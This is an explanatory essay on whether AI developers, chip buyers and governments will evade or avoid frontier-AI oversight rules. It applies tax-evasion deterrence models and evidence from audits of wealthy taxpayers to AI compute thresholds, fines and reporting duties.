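# Will well-resourced actors escape oversight of AI compute and models?

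## What AI oversight rules require and what counts as escaping them

Governments currently oversee AI by requiring the companies that build the most capable models, and the companies that sell or rent them computer chips, to tell an authority what they are doing, ask its permission, or let it watch. Most of these duties are new. The EU's began to apply in August 2025 and California's in January 2026, while the United States Congress has three serious proposals before it but has passed none. These companies are among the richest in the world, and rich people and large firms have a long record of escaping similar duties, above all in tax. Whether the same will happen with AI depends first on what the rules require, because a company cannot escape a rule that never applied to it.

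### Why the rules count computation

Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI models, and the word also covers the chips that supply it. It is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. A common estimate of that total is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments in the training text). Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Extra legal duties begin at a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 in California, so this training run is just above the EU's threshold and about an eighth of California's.

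A data-centre chip like the Nvidia H100 performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second in practice, so one chip would need about 800 years to reach the EU threshold. Ten thousand chips would need a month, and reaching California's threshold in the same time would take a hundred thousand chips.

Regulators care about what a model can do, but Belfield (2024) explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that people often learn a model's capabilities only after training, or even after release. Developers do know their compute budget before training. Compute has also tracked capability reasonably well; for example, OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-2. A high compute threshold also spares small firms, since only a few companies can pay for a frontier training run, and then only once or twice a year.

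A training-compute threshold is still only a proxy for capability, and it is becoming outdated. When California debated SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, critics objected that a fixed threshold would eventually catch routine models and miss smaller, more efficient ones (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025). Ansari (2026) adds in *Beyond Training* that existing thresholds ignore the computation a model uses after training, when it works longer on each answer. Ansari estimates that this could sometimes make up for a hundredfold cut in training compute. Some capable models will therefore fall outside the rules even if no one tries to escape them.

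### Reporting, licensing and monitoring

A reporting duty requires a company to hand over information but doesn't stop it from going ahead with its plans. California's SB 53 is the clearest current example. Center Forward (2026) lists its main parts as published risk assessments and safety disclosures, incident reports, and whistleblower protections for employees. A developer has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to tell an authority if someone's life is in imminent danger. The state learns mostly what the developer chooses to report, so the obvious way to escape oversight is to leave something out.

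Licensing requires a company to get permission before it acts. Under US export controls on advanced chips, the Commerce Department grants or refuses licences according to the chip, the buyer and the destination. None of the laws now in force requires permission to train a model. Belfield outlined such a system in 2024, comparing it to the approval that regulators require before a rocket launch. The United States is closer to requiring a licence to release a model. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that one proposed requirement for approval before release would constrain companies only in proportion to the capacity of the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models.

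Monitoring means that someone outside the company examines its work, either during or afterwards. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model and demand access to it, including its source code. The American equivalent is so far a voluntary pledge. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, but the pledge sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

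### The rules in December 2026

| Rule | Trigger | Duty | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | More than 10^25 FLOP of training compute | Notify the Commission within two weeks; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 (in force) | More than 10^26 FLOP; fullest duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework and model reports; report critical incidents | California Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
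| New York RAISE Act (starts 1 January 2027) | More than 10^26 FLOP; fullest duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | New York Attorney General, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million; $3 million for later violations |
| US chip export controls (in force) | Export of chips above set performance levels to restricted countries or users | Obtain a licence first | Commerce Department; Justice Department for crimes | Criminal: 20 years in prison and $1 million per violation. Civil: about $374,000 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is higher |
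| Executive Order 14409 (in force, voluntary) | A "covered frontier model" | None binding; government access for up to 30 days before release | None | None |
| FRONTIER Act (**not law**) | Frontier models; 10^26 operations in the July 2026 text, since revised | Evaluation by independent verifiers; no binding federal safety standards | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Government may block the model |
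| MONITOR Act (**not law**) | Advanced models, before release | Obtain approval after evaluation by independent verifiers | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Government may block the model |
| SAFE AI Act (**not law**) | Frontier models, before internal or external use | Meet government safety standards; admit government evaluators | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Civil penalties; government may block or halt the model |

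The penalties differ far more than the duties do. A $1 million fine in California is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million, the smallest that the state treats as large. For a developer with $50 billion, it is 0.002%, while the EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. California's fine applies to each violation, but it would take 1,500 violations to match the EU maximum.

Illinois joined California and New York in mid-2026 with a similar law, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). The revenue test in these state laws appears only in the definition of a "large frontier developer", as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out. A company below the revenue threshold that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP therefore still has some duties, but fewer than a large frontier developer.

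President Trump signed an executive order on AI on 2 June 2026. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that Section 3 instructs the national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities, and that a developer may then ask whether its unreleased model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government up to 30 days' access before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, and Just Security argues that it could not lawfully have created one unless a statute authorized it.

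Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's newest models. The Brennan Center (2026) says this amounted to a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew the models until 1 July. In the same month OpenAI, under pressure from the administration, limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to users whom the government had vetted (RANE, *From Laissez Faire to Licensing*, 2026). The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) calls the result "a licensing system in disguise". The progressive Center for American Progress agrees in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and adds that the administration reportedly finalised its framework in early August and declined to publish it.

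The two institutes agree on little else, but they are probably right that the framework amounts to a licence. It is an odd one because it is secret. Licences ordinarily have public criteria, so outsiders can tell whether a company has met them, sidestepped them or lied. Outsiders can't judge this under a secret framework, and a company that declines to take part has not, on paper, escaped oversight.

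Congress could put all this into law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three proposals as they stood on 4 December. All three would set up evaluations under a new regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Its July version, as the Foundation for American Innovation reads it, would have taken precedence over new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure. Representative Lori Trahan's revision drops that provision, and has so far lost the formal support of Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the original. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require approval before release, in effect writing the administration's current practice into law.

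The SAFE AI Act goes furthest, as it would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. CAISI could also require limits on how fast a company's models gain capabilities. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office, lists civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. The act is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost at once, but Hashim and colleagues note that most other measures would take 18 months to start.

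### Four ways out

Suppose a fictional developer, Brackwater, has offices in San Francisco, $600 million in yearly revenue and a plan to train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. California's full set of duties would apply to it.

**Evasion** means breaking a rule and hiding the breach. Brackwater could do this by training the model, publishing none of the required documents and telling anyone who asks that the run stopped at 8 × 10^25 FLOP. **Avoidance** is legal and means arranging affairs so that a rule does not apply. For example, Brackwater could shrink the run to 9 × 10^25 FLOP and report its size truthfully.

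Brackwater could also keep the large training run but have a subsidiary do it in a country with no frontier AI law. This is **regulatory arbitrage**, which is avoidance by moving an activity to a place, legal form or size class with lighter rules. How much Brackwater would gain depends on how each law is written. California counts the revenue of affiliated companies together, so splitting the firm on paper would not bring it under the $500 million threshold. The EU AI Act applies to any provider that puts a model on the European market, wherever the training took place, so moving abroad helps only a company willing to give up European customers.

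Finally, Brackwater could persuade legislators to raise the threshold to 10^27 and then train its model openly. This is **weakening the rule itself**. A rule can be weakened considerably before it takes effect. For example, the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had maximum penalties of $10 million and $30 million, but the version agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul cut them to $1 million and $3 million.

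These categories are not always easy to separate. California counts the compute of later fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) towards the total, so a company that forgot to include it would break the rule without evading it. The distinctions still matter when interpreting evidence. Inspectors who look for violations can find evasion, but avoidance and successful campaigns to weaken the rule leave no violations to find, so a low rate of violations is poor evidence that oversight is working.

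### Who would be doing the escaping

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, carry most of the duties in the table. Chip buyers come next, because an export licence depends on who the buyer is and where the chips will go. The typical offence is diversion, which means delivering controlled chips to a user or country other than the one declared or licensed. Diversion is easier when the authority cannot identify the buyer's beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company.

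Cloud providers rent out chips and can see who is running very large jobs. Ansari reviews proposals to make them identify their customers and keep records, as banks must under money-laundering rules. That would be third-party reporting, in which someone other than the regulated party has a duty to inform the authority. A 2023 US executive order called for reports on large foreign cloud jobs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Neither the EU AI Act nor the state laws in the table require cloud providers to report their customers' training runs.

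A government may enforce the rules, offer lighter ones to attract data centres, or want restricted chips for itself. The last case is by far the hardest to oversee. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for governing models in use and found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

### Why compare AI with tax

Tax authorities have long faced a similar problem. What a taxpayer owes depends on true income, which the taxpayer knows and the authority mostly does not. Regulators are in the same position with training compute, because the developer does the counting. In both fields, the people and companies that matter most can pay for excellent lawyers and choose among many jurisdictions. The comparison is useful mainly because economists have measured tax compliance, using random audits, leaked bank files and comparisons before and after reforms, while frontier AI law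 is too young to have any such record.

The comparison with tax enforcement could mislead in at least three ways, not all in the same direction. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers. That is too few to estimate a violation rate, but a regulator could inspect all of them, which no tax office can do with millions of taxpayers.

Chips are also physical, unlike bank balances. Belfield calculates that the largest training run possible by 2030 would draw about 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people, and notes that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies. This should make large-scale cheating harder than it is in tax, as long as frontier capability still requires enormous training runs. Belfield concedes that better algorithms or training spread over many sites would undercut the argument. A finished model, however,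 is a file that can be moved across borders as easily as money.

Tax evasion is also easier to remedy than the harm AI oversight is meant to prevent. A tax authority that catches an evader five years late can still collect the tax with interest and a penalty, which roughly makes up for the loss. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Late payment can't make up for deaths, so a rate of escape that a finance ministry could tolerate might be far too high for AI.

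## What deterrence theory predicts when the stakes are large

Economists usually treat evasion as a gamble, in which the decision depends on the chance of being caught and on how much the evader would gain or lose. Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo published the standard version for income tax in 1972. Other economists have since changed it in two ways that lead to opposite predictions about large actors. One version predicts more evasion because wealthy actors can pay for secrecy, while the other predicts less because a large firm employs too many people to keep a secret. A frontier developer has both the money and the staff, so both could apply.

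### The basic gamble

In *An Evasive Topic*, Sandmo compares the taxpayer to an investor who divides money between a safe asset and a risky one. Reported income is the safe asset because the tax on it is certain. Hidden income is risky because the taxpayer pays nothing on it if the authority misses it, but pays a penalty rate above the ordinary tax rate if the authority finds it. If t is the tax rate, θ the penalty rate and p the probability that the authority finds and proves the violation (the detection probability), hiding some income pays when t is greater than p × θ.

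The condition is easier to use in terms of the tax at stake. Suppose a taxpayer evades an amount T, and the penalty is f times T on top of paying back T itself. The taxpayer gains T with probability 1 − p and loses f × T with probability p. The expected gain is therefore

(1 − p)T − pfT = T × [1 − p(1 + f)]

and evasion pays when p(1 + f) is below 1. With a penalty of 75% (f = 0.75), evasion pays at any detection probability below about 57%.

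This version assumes a risk-neutral taxpayer, who cares only about the average outcome. Allingham and Sandmo's taxpayer dislikes risk, which limits how much the taxpayer hides but doesn't change the condition for hiding the first dollar.

T drops out of the condition, so someone who could evade $1,000 and someone who could evade $100 million should make the same choice if they face the same odds and the same penalty rate. The basic model therefore gives no reason to expect the rich to be more willing to evade than anyone else.

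The standard model also predicts far more evasion than occurs. In Sandmo's example the penalty rate is twice the tax rate, so evasion pays if the chance of detection is below one half. Realistic audit rates are well under 10%, so nearly everyone should be cheating. Sandmo offers several reasons why they aren't. Employers report most people's wages directly, so hiding wages is pointless. People may also overestimate the chance of an audit, fear the stigma of exposure, or feel bad about cheating. In *Rank-Dependent Utility, Tax Evasion, and Labor Supply*, Eide, Von Simson and Strøm found in Norwegian survey data that social norms help to explain behaviour. A model in which people don't weigh outcomes strictly by their probability also fitted the data better than the standard one.

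The model's predictions about the direction of the effects have better support. The trade publication Tax Notes cites a 2007 review of 20 experiments, which found that raising either the fine or the audit probability increased compliance. The model therefore predicts reasonably well whether a change in the rules will increase or reduce cheating, but it predicts poorly how many people will cheat.

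### Paying for better odds

Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2025), in *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*, extend the model by letting the taxpayer pay a fixed cost to make detection less likely. They wanted to explain why ordinary random audits in the United States had found so little evasion among the highest earners.

Call the cost F and the lower detection probability q. Concealed evasion then has an expected gain of T × [1 − q(1 + f)] − F. Concealment beats plain evasion when

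(p − q)(1 + f)T > F

Suppose an adviser charges $100,000 to set up an offshore structure, meaning a company, trust or account abroad that separates an asset from its owner's home authority. The structure cuts the probability of detection from 50% to 5%, and an evader who is caught owes the tax plus a 75% penalty. The structure then saves the evader an expected 0.45 × 1.75, or about 79 cents, per dollar of evaded tax, so it breaks even when the evaded tax, T, is about $127,000.

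| Tax evaded | Expected gain without the adviser | Expected gain with the adviser | Fee as a share of the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $2,500 | −$81,750 | 500% |
| $127,000 | $15,900 | $15,900 | 79% |
| $1 million | $125,000 | $812,500 | 10% |
| $100 million | $12.5 million | $91.15 million | 0.1% |

The same adviser is worthless to a small evader and almost free to a large one.

More audits of the ordinary kind can make concealment more common. As p rises from 20% to 50%, the amount of tax above which the adviser is worth hiring falls from about $381,000 to $127,000. Guyton and colleagues prove more generally that if audits can't detect a method of concealment, doing more of them makes the method more attractive. Once p passes 57%, plain evasion no longer pays, and the choice is between complying and hiding well. Hiding well pays for anyone with more than about $110,000 at stake,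 however much higher p goes. The extra audits still deter everyone with less at stake.

Deterring the rest requires a higher q or a much higher penalty. If q stays at 5%, the penalty would have to be 19 times the tax. If the penalty stays at 75% of the tax, q would have to rise to 57%, so auditors would usually have to be able to untangle an offshore structure.

The taxpayer in Guyton and colleagues' model is risk-averse, and their proof also assumes that the share of income the taxpayer would like to hide doesn't shrink to nothing as income grows. That assumption would fail if penalties were harsh enough to deter everybody, but they note that authorities very rarely impose penalties like prison. They also don't claim that only the rich hide income. Many self-employed people do it by taking cash, which costs them very little.

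Concealment in this model can also take the form of a legal argument. A taxpayer might pay lawyers to construct a position that is arguably legal, somewhere between evasion and avoidance. The detection probability is then the chance of an audit multiplied by the chance that the taxpayer loses the dispute. Authorities also rarely impose large penalties in such cases. Taxpayers in the top 0.01% by income dispute more than half of the extra tax that auditors assess.

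These tactics also make each audit more expensive. In a second model in the same paper, a tax authority with a fixed budget responds by auditing fewer high-income taxpayers. A rich evader who makes an audit slow and contentious therefore also protects other rich evaders.

### Too many people to keep a secret

In *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?*, Kleven, Kreiner and Saez (2015) try to explain why people in rich countries pay so much of the tax they owe even though audits are rare and penalties are low. They argue that a large, complex firm needs accurate books, which many of its employees see. The firm can keep a second, false set for the tax authority, but any employee who knows the true figures can report them.

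Suppose each person who knows about the evasion has a small, independent chance ε of exposing the firm, whether through a grudge, a guilty conscience or a mistake. If N people know, the probability that at least one exposes it is 1 − (1 − ε)^N. This probability replaces p in the basic gamble, so with a 75% penalty the firm should stop evading once the probability passes 57%.

| People who know | Chance of exposure if ε = 0.1% | Chance of exposure if ε = 1% |
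|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Almost 100% |

If ε is 1%, evasion stops being worthwhile once it involves 85 people. If ε is 0.1%, the threshold is about 850. This deterrent doesn't require clever auditors, as long as the authority follows up on the reports it receives.

Rewards for informants strengthen the effect. If the authority pays a share δ of whatever it recovers, evasion can't last once more than 1/δ people know about it, because at least one of them would earn more by reporting it than by keeping quiet. The US Internal Revenue Service pays 15% to 30% in cases above $2 million. At 15%, someone in a group of seven should report the evasion. That is surely too optimistic. Kleven and colleagues point out that an informant may lose a job and fall out with coworkers, so the reward has to cover those losses too.

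They also report random audits of Danish firms, in which the rate of evasion fell as the number of employees rose. This fits the theory, but the auditors could count only the evasion they found, so large firms that had paid for good concealment would also have looked honest.

The paper itself describes a more serious limit to the theory. The chance of exposure depends on how many people know about the evasion, which can be far fewer than the firm employs. A firm can keep evading if it confines the secret to a small group, and Kleven and colleagues think corporate tax shelters often work this way. A few key accountants understand the shelter, and the savings are enormous relative to the size of the group. If ten people know and ε is 1%, the chance of exposure is about 10%, and evasion is comfortably profitable at a 75% penalty.

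The two predictions therefore conflict less than they appear to. Money should buy effective concealment for a scheme that a handful of people can carry out, but much less for one that needs hundreds.

### How many people know inside an AI company

Suppose Brackwater, the fictional developer, lies about the size of its training run. The engineers who run the chips would know, and so would some finance staff and, if Brackwater rents its chips, probably the cloud provider. Kleven and colleagues allow N to include outsiders who share a firm's information. If 200 people know and ε is 1%, the chance of exposure is 87%.

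Now suppose Brackwater runs a safety test, gets an alarming result and leaves it out of its report. Perhaps ten people know, and the chance of exposure falls back to about 10%. On this theory, a developer would struggle to hide the size of a training run but could hide a test result or an incident fairly easily. This is a problem for laws like California's SB 53, which rely on developers' own reports.

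California's whistleblower protections should raise ε, though nobody has measured it in an AI company. The assumption that each person's chance of speaking out is independent may also fail there. If staff own shares in the company, or believe it must beat a less careful rival, they may all keep quiet for the same reason, and a larger group then adds little risk of exposure. N could also fall over time if software takes over work from engineers, because fewer people would then know.

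### What a fine deters

A tax penalty grows with the tax evaded, but the maximum AI fines in California and the EU don't depend on how much the violator gained. California's is $1 million per violation, and the EU's is 3% of the company's turnover.

Let B be the developer's gain from a violation, P the fine, and p the probability of being caught. A tax evader who is caught has to give the money back, but a developer may keep much of B, for example if it has already released a model ahead of a competitor. In that case the violation is profitable when B is greater than p × P. For a developer with €20 billion in yearly turnover, the EU's maximum fine is €600 million.

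| Detection probability | Largest gain that a $1 million fine offsets | Largest gain that a €600 million fine offsets |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10,000 | €6 million |
| 5% | $50,000 | €30 million |
| 25% | $250,000 | €150 million |
| 50% | $500,000 | €300 million |
| 100% | $1 million | €600 million |

Both columns assume the maximum fine, but the authority can impose less. At the maximum, an EU fine with a 1% chance of detection deters more than a single Californian fine with certain detection. The EU maximum equals about 11 days of this developer's turnover, and the Californian one equals less than half an hour. If releasing a model a day early were worth a tenth of a day's turnover, or about €5 million, a single $1 million fine would not make the violation unprofitable, even if detection were certain.

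A larger fine also makes concealment more valuable. If a developer can cut the detection probability from 50% to 5%, it saves 45% of the fine on average, which is $450,000 under California's maximum and €270 million under the EU's. A developer with only $1 million to lose might not bother to hide, and could treat the fine as a fee. Under the EU's rules, the same developer has good reason either to comply or to hide very carefully. The EU therefore has more need than California of inspectors who can detect concealed violations.

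### What the fine leaves out

A developer caught breaking the rules could lose more than the fine. If L is the total of its other losses, breaking the rules is worthwhile when B is greater than p × (P + L). L could easily be larger than P.

Lost sales are the easiest part to estimate. Export controls kept Anthropic's newest models off the market for nearly three weeks in June 2026. A developer with €20 billion in annual turnover that lost all its sales for that long would lose about €1 billion. A ban on only the newest models would cost less, but perhaps still many times the largest Californian fine.

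Criminal liability works differently because it falls on individuals. In *Corporate Tax Evasion with Agency Costs*, Crocker and Slemrod model a company whose shareholders hire a tax manager. They find that penalties on the manager reduce evasion more than penalties on the shareholders do, even though the company can partly offset sanctions by changing the manager's contract. US export controls carry prison terms, whereas the EU and California fine the company. If the result holds for AI, a chip exporter's executives have a stronger reason to be careful than a model developer's.

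Evasion can also damage a company before anyone discovers it. Chen and Chu argue in *Internal Control vs External Manipulation* that because tax evasion is illegal, it changes the pay contract that an owner can offer a manager. The manager then works less effectively, and the owner bears that cost even if the tax authority never finds out. In an AI company, researchers who disapprove might leave, which would raise the risk of exposure. Customers might also leave if the violation became public.

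These losses could make the difference between the two fines matter less. If L is €1 billion and p is 5%, the expected loss is about €50 million in California and €80 million under the EU's rules, a difference of 60%, even though the EU's fine is 600 times larger. But a legislator would take a risk by counting on this, because L depends on whether customers and staff care, and on whether a government is willing to cut off a developer whose models it uses.

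### The missing numbers

Nobody has measured p, q, F or L for AI. It is most useful to split p, as Guyton and colleagues do, into the chance of an inspection and the chance that the inspection finds the violation. There are few enough frontier developers to inspect them all, so deterrence could depend entirely on whether inspections find violations. A regulator that inspects everyone but finds only one violation in twenty has a detection probability of 5%.

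F may be higher for AI than for tax, because a tax adviser can sell roughly the same offshore structure to hundreds of clients, while each frontier developer would probably have to design its own concealment. This might not add much deterrence, since even an F of €50 million would be far below the €270 million that concealment could save under the EU's fine. It would, however, make concealment too expensive for a company like Brackwater, whose maximum EU fine would be in the tens of millions.

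A company acts on how likely its executives think detection is, and a new regulator with no record could seem much stronger or weaker than it is. The effect of honesty norms is also uncertain. They help explain why ordinary taxpayers cheat less than the basic model predicts, but surveys of Norwegian taxpayers are weak evidence of how a company would behave under pressure from investors and rivals.

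Governments can only partly make up for weak detection with enormous fines, because some violations may be honest mistakes. Kleven and colleagues say that governments cap penalties partly because mistakes are hard to distinguish from deliberate evasion. A developer could miscount its training compute, and few legislatures would want to bankrupt it for that.

The basic model also assumes that anyone who is caught is convicted, as Sandmo acknowledges. But a court may disagree with the authority about what the law requires. This is especially likely under new AI statutes, because courts have had little time to interpret them. A developer with good lawyers and a defensible reading of an untested rule can lower its chance of paying a penalty without hiding anything.

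## Audits and leaked files on wealthy taxpayers

Nobody knows how often an inspection of an AI developer would find an existing violation. There is a rough answer for audits of rich American taxpayers, because Guyton and colleagues checked whether random audits had caught people who later disclosed hidden foreign accounts. The auditors had missed nearly all of them.

### What the random audits found

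The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits the full returns of some randomly chosen taxpayers, mainly to estimate how much tax people underpay nationwide. Guyton and colleagues pooled 105,167 of these random audits for the tax years 2006 to 2013. The IRS samples the rich more heavily, so 12,003 of the audits covered people in the top 1% by reported income.

The auditors found that Americans had left 4.0% of their true income off their returns. The rate was 4% to 5% through most of the income distribution, then fell steeply near the top, to 0.6% in the top 0.01%. These figures include honest mistakes as well as evasion. Taken at face value, they would mean that the very richest Americans reported their income most accurately.

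Wealthy taxpayers have more opportunity to hide income than most people. Employers report wages to the IRS, and auditors found only 0.2% of wages missing. Few third parties report on sole proprietors, who left out 37% of their business income. Wages and pensions make up about 90% of income in the bottom 99%. In the top 0.01%, about two-thirds of income comes from private businesses, capital gains and other sources that the IRS gets much less information about.

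The IRS also runs ordinary audits on people it selects because it suspects them. From 2007 to 2013, these covered about 17% of the top 0.01% each year, and the auditors asked for an extra $967 million a year, or 1.2% of the tax that the whole group owed. The random audits implied that the whole group had underpaid by less than 0.05%, far less than the ordinary audits found in about a sixth of it.

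The 1.2% comes from auditors' first demands, many of which the very rich dispute. But about 96% of the money demanded would have to be cancelled on appeal to bring the figure down to 0.05%. The random audits also have sampling error, and Guyton and colleagues admit that the gap between the two figures may not be statistically significant. But they argue that the ordinary audits surely missed some unpaid tax. If those audits found even half of what the group owed, the random estimate should have been twice the ordinary one, and the data rule that out.

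### Accounts the auditors missed

In 2008 the US government began a crackdown on offshore tax evasion. It took foreign banks to court, obtained customer records, and set up disclosure programmes that let people who came forward pay penalties instead of facing prosecution. Guyton and colleagues matched two groups to their tax returns. The first was 50,020 people who joined the disclosure programmes. The second was 31,752 people with accounts in tax havens who, between 2009 and 2011, first filed the form that US law requires from anyone with more than $10,000 in foreign accounts. Earlier research had found that most of the second group had been evading tax.

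By chance, the IRS had already picked some of the people who came forward for a random audit.

| Who came forward later | Audited at random beforehand | Flagged by the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| All first-time filers of the foreign-account form | 187 | Fewer than 5 |
| First-time filers with haven accounts, in audits that checked for the form | 41 | Fewer than 5 |
| Members of the disclosure programmes, in audits that checked for the form | 98 | Fewer than 5 |

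Auditors did not specifically check for the form before tax year 2009, so the largest group, the 187, is not the fairest test. The two smaller groups reflect worse on the audits, because auditors did check for the form and still flagged at most 10% of one group and 4% of the other.

These samples are small and biased towards audits that failed, because anyone an auditor had caught would have had nothing left to disclose. Guyton and colleagues therefore made a comparison that doesn't depend on the overlap. Nearly 7% of the top 0.01% came forward in one of the two groups, so at least that share had been hiding accounts. The full set of random audits implied a far lower share.

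The auditors failed because an audit that starts from a personal tax return and the taxpayer's own records will rarely find an account held through an offshore structure. In 178 prosecutions for offshore evasion between 2009 and 2021, at least 78% of the defendants had used such a structure, and at least 35% had used several that were intertwined. One of the IRS's most effective tools in the crackdown was a type of court order, and to get one it had to attest that it couldn't otherwise detect the violations.

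### Leaked bank files

People who voluntarily disclose hidden wealth may differ from those who don't. A leaked customer list avoids this problem because customers don't choose whether to appear on it. *Tax Evasion and Inequality* (Alstadsæter, Johannesen and Zucman, 2019) used data leaked from HSBC's Swiss bank to study Scandinavian customers. It estimated that the richest 0.01% of Scandinavians owned 52% of the offshore wealth there, according to Guyton and colleagues.

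The haven accounts in the American disclosures were also concentrated at the top, though less so than in the Scandinavian data. The top 0.01% by income owned 21% of the $124 billion in accounts that first-time filers reported, compared with about 7% of ordinary wealth. The two studies aren't strictly comparable, since the Scandinavian one ranks people by wealth rather than income, and one bank's customers may be unusual. Still, it is quite possible that the richest American evaders were the least likely to come forward.

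A name on a leaked list doesn't prove evasion. It strongly suggested evasion before the crackdown on offshore accounts, when US Senate investigators found that Americans had failed to declare about 90% of the wealth they held at UBS in Switzerland. It is much weaker evidence now that foreign banks must report American customers to the IRS. Using those reports, Johannesen and colleagues (2024) found in *The Offshore World According to FATCA* that over 60% of the top 0.01% own foreign accounts, more than half through partnerships.

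The 60% figure measures ownership of foreign accounts, not tax evasion. Owning a foreign account is legal if the owner declares it and pays tax on the income, and the researchers could count these accounts only because banks had reported them to the IRS. Many of the partnerships are probably investment funds, in which a wealthy person may own a small share without knowing where the fund keeps its money. Reading the 60% as an evasion rate would therefore overstate evasion, while the random audits' 0.6% would understate it.

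### Income inside private companies

Private businesses turned out to be a bigger gap than offshore accounts. Many rich Americans own partnerships or S corporations (a type of private company), which pay no corporate income tax because their profits "pass through" to the owners' personal returns. If the business understates its profit, the owner can copy the wrong figure onto a personal return, and an auditor who checks only that return will find no error.

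Reck, Risch and Zucman (2021) say in *Response to a Comment by Auten and Splinter* that auditors went on to examine the company's own return in fewer than 4% of cases. Across all the random audits, auditors found that 4.6% of pass-through business income was missing, and more than half of that came from the few cases in which they had examined the company's return.

Guyton and colleagues re-examined the IRS's random audits of 4,515 S corporation returns for 2003 and 2004 and found that the companies had under-reported 19.5% of their net business income. Excessive deductions accounted for 69% of the shortfall and unreported sales for 26%. There is no such study for partnerships after 1982.

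However, even these audits found a shortfall of only about 5% for large S corporations whose owners were in the top 0.1%. Perhaps these companies were honest, or too complicated for an ordinary auditor.

To find out which, Guyton and colleagues looked at two tax schemes that the IRS had required participants to disclose. In one, business owners paid deductible premiums to an offshore insurer they also owned. In the other, groups of investors gave up the right to develop a piece of land and claimed a charitable deduction, which in 2018 averaged 4.9 times what they had invested. Participation in both schemes rose steeply with income, even within the top 1%. Almost all the very rich participants in the insurance scheme owned large S corporations, the kind of company that had looked honest in the audits.

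This is good evidence that the auditors missed something, but it can't show how much. Not everyone who disclosed a scheme had broken the law, and two schemes may be weak evidence about everything else a company does.

### Three estimates of the missing income

Nobody has audited a representative sample of rich Americans thoroughly enough to find all their hidden income. Guyton and colleagues therefore added estimates of missing offshore and business income to the random audits' findings, using cautious, middling and aggressive assumptions. In the middle case, they assumed that Americans held $1,058 billion in havens in 2007, that owners hid 95% of this wealth, and that it earned a taxable 6% a year. This gave about $60 billion of missing offshore income. Their middle estimate for missing business income was about $130 billion.

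| | Random audits alone | Low estimate | Benchmark | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American wealth in tax havens, 2007 | | $750 billion | $1,058 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| Unreported share of pass-through business income | | 19.5% | 20% | 26% |
| Top 1%'s share of all unreported income | 11.4% | 20.7% | 33.0% | 44.2% |
| Top 0.01%'s share of all unreported income | 0.6% | 2.1% | 7.5% | 14.5% |
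| Unreported part of the top 1%'s own income | 2.3% | 5.6% | 9.2% | 14.9% |

The low estimate and the benchmark assume almost the same rate of under-reporting by businesses. They differ mostly in how they divide the unreported income among owners. The low estimate relies on the S corporation audits, including the finding that large companies with very rich owners report fairly honestly. The benchmark assumes that owners at every income level under-report at the same rate. Much of the gap between 20.7% and 33.0% therefore depends on a judgement about whether the auditors found no violations because there were none or because they missed them.

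Under the low estimate, the top 1% fail to report about the same share of their income as everyone else. The data therefore show that the rich are not much more honest than other taxpayers, but the claim that they are less honest depends on the stronger assumptions.

The benchmark attributed 36% of haven wealth to the top 0.01%. That estimate has held up, as Johannesen and colleagues later found a share of about 33% in the banks' reports for 2015 to 2018.

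### Auten and Splinter's objections

The economists Gerald Auten and David Splinter criticized an earlier version of the estimates in May 2021, arguing that the estimates had an "inherent upward bias" at the top. Their criticism is part of a larger debate about how much American inequality has grown. According to Reck and colleagues, Auten and Splinter disputed how much of the offshore and business income missed by random audits should be attributed to the rich, but not that the audits miss a lot of it.

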